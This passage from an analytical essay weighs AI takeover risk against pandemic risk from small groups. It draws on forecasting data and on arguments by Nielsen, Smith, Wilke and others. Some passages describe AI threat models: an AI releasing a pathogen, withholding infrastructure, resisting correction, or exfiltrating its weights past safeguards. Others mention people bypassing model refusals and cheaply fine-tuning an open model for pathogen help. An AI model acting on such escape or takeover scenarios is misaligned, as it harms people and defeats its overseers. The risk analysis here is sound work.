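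AI-assisted pandemics are also a problem because a respondent might count them under AI, under pandemics, or under both. Suppose someone gives AI 10% and engineered pandemics 3.3%, as Ord did, and 2 percentage points are for pandemics in which AI plays some part. If we then sort cases by who holds the harmful aim, the same two figures could imply different risks from AI takeover and from small groups, depending on where the respondent counted those 2 points.

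| What the 2 points represent | Takeover | People | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using AI, counted only under AI | 8% | 5.3% | 1.5 |
| People using AI, counted under both | 8% | 3.3% | 2.4 |
| An AI system releasing a pathogen, counted under both | 10% | 1.3% | 7.7 |

The tournament may contain an example of this confusion. The median biorisk expert expected no biological weapon to kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, whether a state or anyone else used it. Yet the biorisk experts also gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 10% of humanity by 2100. They may have expected the danger to come after 2050, or they may not have connected the two answers. Williams suggests that they may instead have been thinking of an AI system releasing a pathogen, and did not regard it as a "non-state actor". In that case, part of the 3% is an estimate of the risk from AI takeover.

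### Who answered the questions

Most of these figures come from people who were already worried about catastrophes. Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed people at a conference on global catastrophic risk and excluded missing answers, some of which may have meant zero. The tournament's organisers advertised for experts partly through groups that work on existential risk. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Williams says that the biorisk experts are unlikely to be representative of their field. Only 14 took part at the start, mostly graduate students, and seven completed the survey that produced the figures in the table.

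This selection probably raises the estimates for both dangers, but its effect on the ratio is harder to predict. In the tournament's expert rows, AI experts estimated AI risk and biorisk experts estimated biological risk. If AI experts exaggerate AI risk by more than biorisk experts exaggerate biological risk, the ratio is too high. The superforecasters' ratio does not have this problem because the same people answered both questions.

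AI researchers in a broader sample disagree just as much about the risk from AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites answers from 1,321 of them. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Language models' answers to the same question had a mean of 10.2%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Answers from newer models were closer together than those from older ones. This similarity adds little evidence about the risk, since the models are trained on much the same writing, which includes estimates like Ord's.

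### Four months of argument

The tournament's organisers hoped that discussion would bring participants' views closer together. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, they planned to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction. Participants worked in teams and wrote down their reasons, with prizes for good explanations. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views. The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about AI.

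The arguments about AI were mostly the same as in the wider debate, though sceptics added that an AI system would have little reason to spend resources on killing people in remote places. The organisers kept human extinction from engineered pathogens out of the discussions because they feared that written arguments might help an attacker. The table therefore compares pandemic forecasts from a survey with AI forecasts that people had debated for months.

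The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a collaboration between a smaller group of 22 people, who also disagreed about AI. The concerned participants gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%, a ratio of about 170. That is far larger than most of the ratios between AI and pandemic risk, so which group one believes about AI can matter more than how either group ranks the two dangers.

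Waiting for the outcome will not settle which estimate is right either. If humanity survives to 2100, someone who began by thinking the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally likely to be right should be only 50.7% confident in the lower figure. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback about accuracy arrives slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

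The organisers therefore rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would forecast. Hadshar reports that those who did this best gave lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five, put it at 0.24%. This skill may go with good judgement, but superforecasters did better only at predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

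### Forecasters' record on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%.

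This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters on AI, but perhaps not much less. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did worse than a rule that extended the current trend. Better short-term forecasters did not hold systematically different views about long-term risk. A forecaster could also underestimate AI's skill at mathematics and still be right that AI will not try to take over.

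Faster AI progress should raise estimates of takeover risk. After the tournament, superforecasters said that they would put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply do any human job, arrived by 2070. That is more than four times their estimate for extinction from AI without this condition. But estimates of the danger from empowered small groups also need to be corrected for AI progress. In the 2025 biosecurity study, better AI raised the median expert's estimate of epidemic risk fivefold. The two increases are not strictly comparable because the outcomes and respondents differ, but they suggest that faster progress could make both dangers much larger and leave the ratio between them roughly unchanged.

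The forecasters underestimated how well models would do on tests, but they overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory. Before the laboratory trial with novices, the median forecaster expected 27% of participants with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The median forecast was 40% among virologists, the least accurate group, and 16% among superforecasters. Causing a catastrophe requires practical success, so the overestimate may matter more when estimating the danger from small groups.

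The wording of a question can also mislead the people who report the answers. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a critic found an error in how the institute had presented one early question, and the institute corrected its report. The question involved predicting other people's judgements, which is different from predicting what will happen.

### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

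David Thorstad, whose objections to the theory of power-seeking AI came up earlier, thinks that effective altruists greatly exaggerate existential risks. In the part of his series *Exaggerating the risks* that covers biology, he gives a dozen reasons to doubt that the risk is high, then examines whether the published arguments overcome that doubt. He first finds little credible support for Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimates, even though many of them are orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists. He then argues that Ord does not sufficiently support his estimate of 1 in 30.

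One reply is that Ord's estimate covers existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, so evidence that a pathogen could not kill everyone counts only partly against his figure. But anyone who defends the figure by appealing to permanent collapse has to explain why the survivors would never rebuild.

Defenders of high estimates can also argue that the best evidence is too dangerous to publish. The tournament's organisers restricted discussion because of that danger. But outsiders cannot tell whether an argument is good if they are not allowed to read it. The tournament's biorisk experts offer limited support for Ord, because their estimate of 1% is about a third of his. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% is more than 300 times lower than Ord's.

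Thorstad convincingly criticizes Ord's reasoning, but showing that nobody has justified a risk of 1 in 30 does not establish that the true risk is 1 in 10,000. Someone who sees a 10% chance that engineering makes extinction feasible, and a 10% chance that somebody would then cause it within a century, gets a 1% risk without being sure of either step. Thorstad could fairly object that those two numbers also need justification.

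His criticism changes the comparison only if it applies to one danger more than the other. If he is right about pandemics and Ord is right about AI, AI is much more than three times as dangerous as pandemics. If Ord exaggerated both by the same factor, his ratio is right and both dangers are smaller than he estimated. *Critical review of The Precipice* disputes both of Ord's figures and points out that their size matters for Ord's main thesis, that humanity is living through a short period of unusually high risk. Risks of 0.01% and 0.0033% would have the same ratio as 10% and 3.3%, but the period would not be one of unusually high risk.

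## How analysts set priorities between the two dangers

The larger of two risks does not always deserve more effort, because extra work may reduce the smaller one by more. Suppose, for illustration, that AI takeover has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and small groups have a 2% chance. If another $100 million would cut the takeover risk by a hundredth, to 9.9%, or the small-group risk by a tenth, to 1.8%, it would be better spent on the small-group risk. Analysts therefore have to judge how much extra work would reduce each risk. They also have to judge whether work on one danger makes the other worse.

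### Knowledge as the common danger

Nielsen treats the question of who controls AI as secondary. In his view, a deep enough understanding of nature always gives people the power to do both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and he thinks the benefits were inseparable from the weapons. Superintelligent systems would make such discoveries much faster, so the danger would grow even if the systems always obeyed people. He adds that the emphasis on rogue machines has led many people who find takeover implausible to dismiss every existential risk from AI.

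Nielsen's main example of alignment work that may have backfired is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, and that success helped start an expensive race towards superintelligence. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety", because companies pay for it anyway to make their products attractive. He thinks an extra researcher can almost always do more good elsewhere, for example on governance, a slowdown or new institutions. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

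In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares an aligned AI system to a safe match. Societies rely on fire-resistant materials, alarms and building codes to protect against fire, rather than on making matches safe. His earlier essay cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires. He argues that one well-behaved AI system likewise offers little protection if armies, companies and hobbyists can build others with fewer restrictions. The comparison suits misuse better than takeover, because an AI system attempting takeover, unlike a fire, would have its own aims and could plan ways around safeguards.

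Whether alignment work does more harm than good depends on how much it speeds up AI. Suppose it lowers the risk of takeover from 10% to 8% but brings powerful AI forward by two years. Suppose also that small groups have a 0.5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe each year with such AI and 0.1% without it. The two extra years then add about 0.8 percentage points of risk, less than the 2 points saved. Alignment work would have to bring powerful AI forward by about five years to cancel its benefit. Nielsen gives no such figures, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the effect. His argument about funding is stronger, since companies have an obvious reason to pay for products that follow instructions and hardly any to pay for pandemic defences.

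### Objections to Nielsen

In June 2025 Nielsen added a postscript with objections to his essay. Some readers had asked whether he wanted superintelligent systems to operate uncontrolled. He answered that control is one part of safety, as strong arms are one part of swimming, and that a swimmer who trains only their arms will eventually get worse.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, raised a harder objection. He argued that if a single AI system ends up dominating the world, everything depends on that system's aims, so alignment is the goal. Nielsen replies that even then alignment would be a subsidiary goal, and one that the market will probably always fund. He also thinks alignment work has so far brought such a system closer, while perhaps making it less likely that only one system ends up dominant. He admits the question is very complicated. This reply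 would not satisfy someone who thinks companies pay for the wrong kind of alignment, the kind that makes a product pleasant to use but fails once a system is powerful enough to resist correction.

Other readers pointed out that an aligned system could help with defence. Developers might train it to avoid any technology that human institutions could not keep up with. A superintelligent system should be able to foresee the dangers of such technologies, since people foresaw the nuclear chain reaction before anyone achieved one and have foreseen the dangers of mirror life while it is still hypothetical. But this training would restrain only systems whose owners wanted them restrained, and Nielsen expects armies and others to want something different.

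AI systems might also take over without a new weapon. If they already ran ordinary robots and much of the world's infrastructure, they could agree to stop supplying what people need to live. If so, humanity could be at risk from AI even in a universe with no recipe for ruin, and preventing the discovery of dangerous technologies would not be enough. Nielsen could say that superintelligence is itself the dangerous technology. He concedes that the first such system would probably be extremely expensive, and so a poor example of something cheap and easy to make, but he expects cheaper ones to follow.

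Another reader accepted that the danger exists whether or not people can control superintelligence, but thought the right response depends on whether they can. If they can, companies and countries should coordinate its development. If not, they should pause, or prepare to live alongside systems that direct themselves. That seems right, and it means there is no single remedy for the common cause Nielsen identifies.

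### Bioterrorism above rogue AI

In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), the economist and blogger Noah Smith says his greatest fear is AI-assisted bioterrorism. He imagines a terrorist who bypasses the safeguards of a near-frontier AI model, uses it to design many lethal viruses, and has it hack automated laboratories around the world to make them. He says he is not a biologist and does not know whether this is possible. But he expects competition to push people out of laboratory work wherever machines are cheaper, leaving fewer people to notice that something is wrong.

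Smith considers two kinds of attack by AI systems lower priorities. In the first, a system tries to replace humanity. It would have to control the whole chain of production, from mines and chip factories to robot factories, and robotics is still fairly rudimentary. Smith also expects a system capable of this to understand that peaceful coexistence is a better long-term strategy than genocide. In the second, AI systems disable the software that runs farm machinery when few people can still write code, and most of humanity starves. Smith worries less about this because several companies make competing systems, and people could ask one to repair the damage done by another. His argument depends on the systems being independent of one another, which Amodei doubts.

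Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses and proteins on computers, thinks Smith is wrong about the biology. Belshaw quotes his reply in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. Wilke accepts that someone might one day kill hundreds or even a couple of thousand people with an AI-designed agent, but he is quite confident that an attack killing millions is not a concern for at least a few decades. Viruses generally face a trade-off between how lethal they are and how easily they spread. Seasonal flu, for example, infects the upper airways and spreads easily, while bird flu infects the lower lungs, which makes it more severe but limits its spread. Nobody has done the basic science needed to get around this trade-off, and Wilke thinks an AI system could not work it out without long and expensive experiments. He regards Covid-19 as close to the worst case,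 because it killed millions while being mild enough for many people to ignore.

Wilke's point about experiments is the strongest part of his reply, because nobody can predict many biological effects from theory. But Smith assumes that automated laboratories will be able to run the experiments, so he and Wilke disagree partly about how soon that will happen. The trade-off is also only a tendency, since smallpox spread widely and killed about three in ten of the people it infected. Wilke calls it "virtually impossible" to design a virus with AI, yet Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that researchers have already done so. Those viruses infect bacteria and are more than 90% similar to existing ones, so they are far from what Smith fears.

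Smith's scenario also requires a terrorist who wants to kill everyone, and even ordinary terrorism is rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, the founder of an organisation that works on long-term risks, as saying that most people do not want to commit terrorism because "they're busy".

Smith's ranking depends on what he counts as a catastrophe, since it covers only ways people might die. In an earlier post he argued that AI will inevitably disempower humanity, but he can imagine this going well, with AI systems running civilisation and looking after people. By the definitions used here, a permanent loss of control against human wishes is an AI takeover even if everyone is comfortable. Someone who shared all of Smith's expectations but thought this outcome terrible would rank takeover first by a wide margin. Smith's low ranking for robot armies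 also applies to the near future, since he expects AI to need human hands only "for years to come".

### Why others put alignment first

Some analysts think the risk from AI systems themselves should come before everything else. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's collection of essays on resilience writes that other resilience efforts are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. But a plague that killed everyone would make alignment research equally pointless, so this argument can put AI first only if AI is much more likely than other threats to cause extinction. The contributor does believe that AI may well, "more likely than not", disempower or destroy humanity.

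A better reason to put alignment first is that a misaligned superintelligent system could defeat the safeguards against other dangers. Police, hospitals and laboratories protect people from a cult's attack only while people control them, and such a system could take control of all three. An aligned system could help prevent the attack. Solving alignment would therefore help against both dangers, while a vaccine would help only if the AI or the cult used a disease it protects against.

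Chris Leong makes a similar argument in a discussion under *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk* (YonatanK, 2025). He thinks that defensive technology and better institutions can only delay a catastrophe, because they are imperfect, but that an aligned superintelligence could protect people almost perfectly and permanently. Nielsen fears that this would require a dictatorship. Leong suggests several alternatives, including a joint project by all countries, a merger of rival factions' AI systems, and a "minimal singleton", a dominant system that prevents catastrophes and otherwise leaves people alone. He agrees that most of these ideas are weak individually but thinks they make a decent case together. It is less clear that they add up to a plan, because only one has to work but nobody knows which.

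The pseudonymous YonatanK started that discussion to draw attention to a danger that alignment could make worse. A small group might use perfectly obedient AI to kill everyone else. Most terrorists could not expect to survive such an attack, but a group with such AI could plan to live on after everyone else was dead. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, doubts that people could stay in charge for long, because superintelligent systems would soon do most of the thinking behind their decisions. If he is right, the group's attack could turn into an AI takeover.

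Seth Herd replied that he takes the risk seriously but does not think it would end humanity's prospects, because the survivors would probably rebuild civilisation, which might eventually contain more joy than suffering. YonatanK responded to a similar comment that most people care above all about whether they, their friends and their relatives are killed. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has little reason to distinguish between extinction and a massacre that spares a few hundred people. Extinction may seem far worse to those who care mainly about future generations, and they will therefore give more weight to AI takeover, which is more likely to be permanent.

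Priorities this strong can justify accepting other catastrophes. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quotes Yudkowsky's proposal that diplomats should treat the prevention of AI extinction as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run some risk of such a war. If humanity could recover from a nuclear war but not from an AI takeover, the proposal makes sense to someone nearly certain that unrestrained AI development will end in takeover. It looks reckless to someone who puts the risk at 5%, because the war might kill billions of people to prevent a takeover that probably would not have happened.

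### Closed models and open models

Restricting access is the most obvious way to keep AI from small groups. The science writer Philip Ball wants much stricter controls on who can obtain the genetic data of viruses (Ball, in *AI is designing viruses*). Few people need such data, so these controls would place little burden on the public and would hardly change who holds power.

Restrictions on AI models themselves have much wider effects. If only a few companies and governments can use the most capable systems, their leaders gain power over everyone else. A commenter on Smith's post warns that the chief executive of an AI company could use control of widely deployed systems to seize power, especially once those systems ran much of the economy and the armed forces. The effect on the risk of AI takeover is harder to predict. A few closed systems are easier to monitor than thousands of open ones,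 but if the whole economy depended on one model, a fault in its training could affect everything at once.

Open release has roughly the opposite effects. Anyone can study an open model, adapt it and use it for defence, but attackers can study and adapt it too, and nobody could switch off every copy of a dangerous one. Nielsen suggests judging safety work by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society. He tentatively supports open models, partly because outsiders can test them more thoroughly. But he also cites a study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. They concluded that releasing more capable models would spread the means to make biological weapons, however good the safeguards. If Nielsen accepts that finding, his support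 for open release is hard to reconcile with his view of the main danger.

A government could take a middle course by allowing open release below some level of dangerous ability and forbidding it above that level. At present this would gain little time, since leading open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking in AISI's comparison. That is long enough to repair software but not to vaccinate a population.

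### Policing and world government

The Next Web (2019) lists four ways Bostrom thinks humanity could make a vulnerable world safer. One is to restrict technological development, which would sacrifice many of technology's benefits. Another is to ensure that no large population has the usual human range of motives, which would mean changing or excluding millions of people. The other two are for states to establish extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance, and Bostrom thinks general protection would require both.

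A programme aimed only at small groups would look quite different from one aimed only at AI takeover, because policing and governance address different problems. Preventive policing would stop a cult or a lone scientist, but it would do little about a company that legally trained a misaligned system. Global governance might restrain that company and its foreign competitors, but it would not find a secret laboratory without better policing.

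Both remedies could enable tyranny. Bostrom says there is a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance and policing, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* calls his proposal a one-size-fits-all antidote. A commenter replied that Bostrom discusses the drawbacks himself and considers the reason only about as strong as his hypothesis is probable. The essay's author conceded that some of the wording was sloppy.

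Still, the critics have a good point, because surveillance could do more permanent harm than the disasters it is meant to prevent. Suppose constant surveillance would eliminate a 10% chance of a disaster that met Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and humanity would have a 5% chance of never recovering from such a disaster. Surveillance would then prevent a 0.5% chance of existential catastrophe. If it also created a 1% chance of a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, it would save a huge number of lives on average but make an existential catastrophe more likely.

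AI makes the dilemma worse. Governments do not have enough staff to watch everyone, but AI systems could do it for them. A system that monitored everyone and directed the police would already have much of what it needed for an AI takeover, so using it to guard against small groups would increase that danger.

Nielsen hopes for surveillance that limits what its operators can do. He notes that monitoring has been important to safety in aviation, nuclear power and public health, and he wants the limits built into the technology so that people don't have to trust the authorities. For example, encryption could let a company check an order for genetic material against a list of dangerous sequences without learning what the customer was making. Inspectors might use physical tests to verify a nuclear weapon without learning its design. Nielsen says nobody yet knows how to build a whole system like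 this. Such tools are also better at checking specific objects than at detecting a conspiracy, so they would protect privacy partly by leaving many plots undetected.

### Hurrying, waiting and exposure

Slower AI development would give researchers more time to solve alignment, but it would leave humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. The argument for speed is that an aligned superintelligence could shut down dangerous research or stop infections from spreading, so every year without one is another year in which a plague could end civilisation. On this view, some risk of takeover is worth accepting to get that protection sooner.

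*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) rejects this argument. It grants that AI models may refuse to help attackers, but people can get around refusals, and some developer will probably have weaker safeguards than the rest. The more serious problem is that AI speeds up biology as a whole, and researchers cannot advance a science without also learning the parts an attacker needs. If AI packs a century of progress into ten years, scientists may know how to make an extinction-level pathogen by 2036, even if no AI system ever helps with a weapon. Governments would then have a tenth of the time they would otherwise have had to notice the danger and respond.

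According to the essay, AI could remove the biological danger only by controlling what everyone does with their knowledge, which would mean controlling the world. The danger lasts from the first fast AI progress until that control is in place. Shortening this period lowers biological risk but leaves less time to solve alignment, so the scenarios with the least biological risk have the most takeover risk.

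This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to make biology safer straight away, but it goes too far in places. The essay dismisses the balance between attack and defence as irrelevant because the ability to make such a weapon would rise from zero to above zero. An ability just above zero might still pose very little risk if buildings filtered their air and vaccines arrived within weeks. There are also many partial measures short of total control, such as screening orders for genetic material.

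Commenters on the essay raised the same issue. One pointed to computer security, where defenders with early access to a capable model can fix the flaws it finds before attackers get anything similar. Another replied that defence has the advantage in most of computer security, but what is known about biology is less encouraging. The same person suspected that people whose real fear is takeover are using biology as a convenient argument against AI. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. A third commenter agreed that general acceleration is dangerous but argued that people can also steer AI, for instance by collecting data and training models to monitor disease.

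An example shows how the two risks trade off. Suppose that building powerful AI now carries a 10% risk of takeover, and that waiting ten years would lower the risk to 8%. Suppose also that small groups pose a constant annual risk of existential catastrophe until then, and that powerful AI ends this risk if people keep control of it. Without the delay, humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With the delay, its chance is 92% multiplied by the chance of surviving the ten years.

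If the annual hazard is 0.1%, humanity has a 99.0% chance of surviving the delay and a 91.1% chance overall, so the delay is worthwhile. If the hazard is 0.5%, those figures fall to 95.1% and 87.5%, and not waiting is better. The two choices are equally good at about 0.22% a year. The table gives this break-even hazard for other delays. A delay is worthwhile only if the true hazard is below the break-even value.

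| Takeover risk falls from 10% to | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 30-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.22% a year | 0.11% a year | 0.04% a year |
| 8% | 0.44% a year | 0.22% a year | 0.07% a year |
| 5% | 1.1% a year | 0.54% a year | 0.18% a year |

Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 over a century, comes to about 0.034% a year if the risk is spread evenly. At that rate, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of takeover from 10% to anything below about 9.7%. Even someone who takes pandemics as seriously as Ord does should therefore accept a ten-year delay for a fairly small gain in safety from AI. Counting other dangers, such as nuclear war, would raise the required gain somewhat.

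The example assumes that powerful AI would end the small-group hazard, and this assumption favours speed. If powerful AI left the hazard unchanged, any reduction in takeover risk would justify a delay. If it raised the hazard permanently, a delay would reduce both dangers while it lasted. If it raised the hazard for a few years and then ended it, as the essay on biological risk suggests, a delay would only postpone those years, but people could use the extra time to build defences.

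Calls to stop AI development usually come from people with much higher estimates of takeover risk. The 2026 essay in Imagining the Digital Future advocates an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems and says that other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If takeover risk were 50% and a ten-year ban lowered it to 40%, the ban would be worthwhile at any annual hazard below about 1.8% during the ban. An indefinite ban is harder to justify this way, because exposure to that hazard keeps growing while alignment may not keep improving.

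The case for delay also depends on whether a ban would work. Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about a treaty to limit large data centres. One predicted that both the United States and China would cheat by building hidden ones, and another answered that each country's secret services would make this very difficult. The second reader added that a limit on hardware would not control advances in software, some of which companies keep as trade secrets. If a ban stopped only the careful developers, the delay would add risk from small groups without making takeover less likely.

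These calculations leave out people who would die of ordinary diseases during a delay. The essay on biological risk accepts that AI could improve medicine but treats this benefit as too small to justify risking extinction. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive and expects AI to cure ageing could reasonably accept more risk of takeover to get that cure sooner.

### Building defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, uses the term "d/acc" for a strategy of speeding up technologies that protect people. The *d* can stand for defensive or decentralised, because he wants protection that does not depend on a powerful central authority. d/acc resembles Bostrom's older proposal of differential technological development, to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. It appeals in this debate because it could reduce the danger from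 small groups without monitoring everyone or letting a few control AI.

Smith and Wilke disagree about engineered viruses, but both would have reason to support the measures Wilke recommends, which include early detection of new pathogens, routine vaccination, faster vaccine development, new antiviral drugs and cleaner indoor air. These would save lives in a natural pandemic even if the terrorist attack Smith describes never happened, so work on them does not have to wait until the disagreement is settled.

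Nielsen mentions two more speculative ideas. One, from Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs the biotechnology company Red Queen Bio, is a wearable device that would detect a threat in the air and adjust the wearer's immune system in response. The other is to secure the places where people live and work. Nielsen credits Carl Shulman with the observation that high-containment laboratory space costs only a few times as much as property in San Francisco, which suggests that rich countries could afford far more protection if biological disasters became common. Poor countries might not be able to, and a pathogen that killed a large share of their people would still be a global catastrophe.

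Some measures help against both dangers. A company that guards its models against theft keeps them from criminals and makes it harder for a misaligned system to smuggle out a copy of itself. Better computer security protects power stations from both human and AI attackers. Firms that screen orders for genetic material would hinder both a cult and an AI system without its own laboratory. Smith quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario in which a hostile system starts by ordering biological materials online, so screening might at least delay it.

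Defences such as air filters and vaccines are weaker against takeover than against small groups, because a superintelligent system could look for a way round them. They would also be useless against a system that gained power through money, persuasion or control of infrastructure. They might still be a good investment for someone who considers takeover the larger danger, if companies already pay for most alignment research and few people pay for clean air.

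Buildings and public institutions change slowly, though, and they may not have much time to adapt to AI. Faster progress on defence would probably require AI systems, which come mostly from the companies whose power Nielsen wants to limit. Nielsen finds that even his own work now draws him towards those companies, and he has asked anyone who knows how to avoid this to get in touch.
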